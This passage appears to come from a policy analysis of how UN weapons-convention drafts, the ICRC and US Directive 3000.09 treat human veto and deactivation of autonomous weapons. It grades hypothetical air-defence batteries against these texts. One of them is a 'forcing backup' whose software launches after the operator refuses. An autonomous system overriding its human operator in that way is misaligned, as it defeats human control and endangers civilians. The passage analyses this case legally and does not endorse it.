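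The ICRC treats some powers to intervene as a minimum. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep the draft's specific measures on judgement and control. Human Rights Watch lists these as a responsible chain of command, limits on the weapon's operation, a guarantee that only a human can change its targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise it. The ICRC's delegate argued that all of them are necessary, although Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The delegate added that two of the measures, apparently including deactivation, already contain the word "can", so they require a user to be able to do something even if she never does it. On this view, an unused power counts towards control as long as the user could actually exercise it.

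How much control an override gives people depends on how the requirement is worded. The draft of December 2025 called for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner and/or" that contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that switched itself off after an hour could comply even if nobody could stop it sooner. Deactivating a weapon also differs from vetoing a single engagement, since an abort command leaves the battery running, while a master switch stops everything but may take longer. A switch that takes two minutes to work could not save an airliner that an interceptor will hit in ten seconds.

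The drafts are an imperfect guide to the final report. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair removed a paragraph on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The ICRC also wanted two limits that the draft lacked: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The second limit would exclude objects such as a bus carrying soldiers, which may later carry civilians. An air-defence battery would formally satisfy both limits, but its software could mistake an aircraft full of evacuees for a missile, so someone would still need to catch the error.

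### Two more years of talks

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, according to A News. The committee handles disarmament and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly. At the weapons convention's review conference in November, more than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, but decisions require consensus, so a few opponents can block them. The conference instead gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding.

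Supporters of a binding treaty argue that autonomous weapons are spreading faster than the talks are progressing. At a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria warned that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. It saw no prospect that another round of discussion would settle the questions the last one left open. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons that target people would probably spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

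Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Turkey also opposes using the experts' work as a step towards a binding instrument. The United States and Russia reportedly resisted an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

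Much of this dispute is about whether existing law settles how humans must control a weapon. It settles rather little about override. An attacker must take feasible precautions, but the law does not specify whether a three-second veto counts as one, so two armies could apply the same rule to identical batteries and reach opposite conclusions. This supports Austria's worry about diverging interpretations. A treaty might not remove the problem, because any text that passes by consensus needs the support of governments that reject ongoing control, and they could accept a word like "appropriate" more easily than a number of seconds.

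### Grading control by use

Amoroso and Tamburrini's five-level scheme, described earlier, is more specific than either text about when a veto is enough. They adapted it from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who ranked forms of supervision from a human who deliberates about a target before starting an attack down to a machine that attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey rejects outright the fourth level, control by a time-limited veto. A short countdown encourages people to defer to the machine and leaves them no time to question it. The veto also reverses the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, because a weapon that fires by default will attack if the operator is unsure.

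Amoroso and Tamburrini are more lenient, but only for the defence of sites or vehicles with people in them. This exception is easiest to justify where hardly any civilians could be in range, as around a warship in open water. Sharkey's objection still largely holds at a base beside a scheduled air route, where a track of uncertain identity may well be an airliner.

The exception closely resembles the American one for operator-supervised weapons, although the defaults differ. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have humans select targets unless there is a good reason to accept less control, and they rule out weapons that nobody can stop. The American directive allows such weapons after senior review. It also exempts from that review supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, where firing by default would protect equipment, not lives.

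### The four batteries

The table shows how the texts apply to the four versions of the hypothetical air-defence battery, assuming that the operator has only the controls already described, the battery cannot deactivate itself, and a successful "abort" counts as deactivation.

| Version | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva definition | Ability to deactivate | Graded scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing backup | Autonomous; needs senior review | Covered | No | Level 3 if she fires, level 5 if she refuses |
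| Blocking backup | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not required | Level 3 |
| Working veto | Autonomous but supervised; exempt from senior review | Covered | Yes | Level 4 |
| Failed veto | Supervised by design, but faulty | Covered | No | Level 4 on paper, level 5 in fact |

A requirement that somebody be able to deactivate the weapon is not met if the operator's veto would fail, because the requirement concerns what would happen if she tried to stop the weapon. The American directive defines a supervised weapon by how it is designed, so a battery whose command link is dead stays in that class. But the directive also counts degraded communications as a failure that designers must make less likely and less harmful. It requires the console to give operators "transparent feedback on system status", so a console that does not show that the link is dead breaches this requirement.

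The blocking backup fits the directive well. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, the directive requires it to end the engagement or ask the operator for more input. A mechanism that ends the engagement works like a blocking backup, because it stays idle unless events depart from what was intended and then stops the attack, although it enforces the humans' intentions and does not overrule them.

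Neither the directive nor the December draft mentions a forcing backup, but the directive's rules apply to one indirectly. A battery that launches after its operator refuses is autonomous under the directive, because it can engage without her intervention. She cannot end the engagement, so the battery does not qualify for the exemption for operator-supervised systems that defend bases. The console must also show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, so a *hidden* forcing backup cannot comply.

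The directive's provisions on testing could reveal a hidden backup. They refer to a "state transition matrix", which describes the operating states a weapon can move between. Such a matrix includes transitions that have never occurred, and changes to it may require new tests of the whole system. A tester with a complete matrix would find the path from "operator refuses" to "launch" even if the battery had never followed it.

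The directive offers the operator's refusal little protection if the commander installs the backup openly and the senior officials approve it. It aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning force against targets that "commanders or operators" did not intend. A launch that the commander wanted and the operator refused is unintended if this means targets that either of them did not intend, but not if it means only targets that neither intended.

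The Geneva measure on mission parameters is similarly open to interpretation. If her refusal changes the battery's mission, software that ignores it alters the mission without human permission. If the commander's earlier order still defines the mission, the software is only carrying it out. Turkey's recorded understanding is that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a human has already authorised, which favours the commander.
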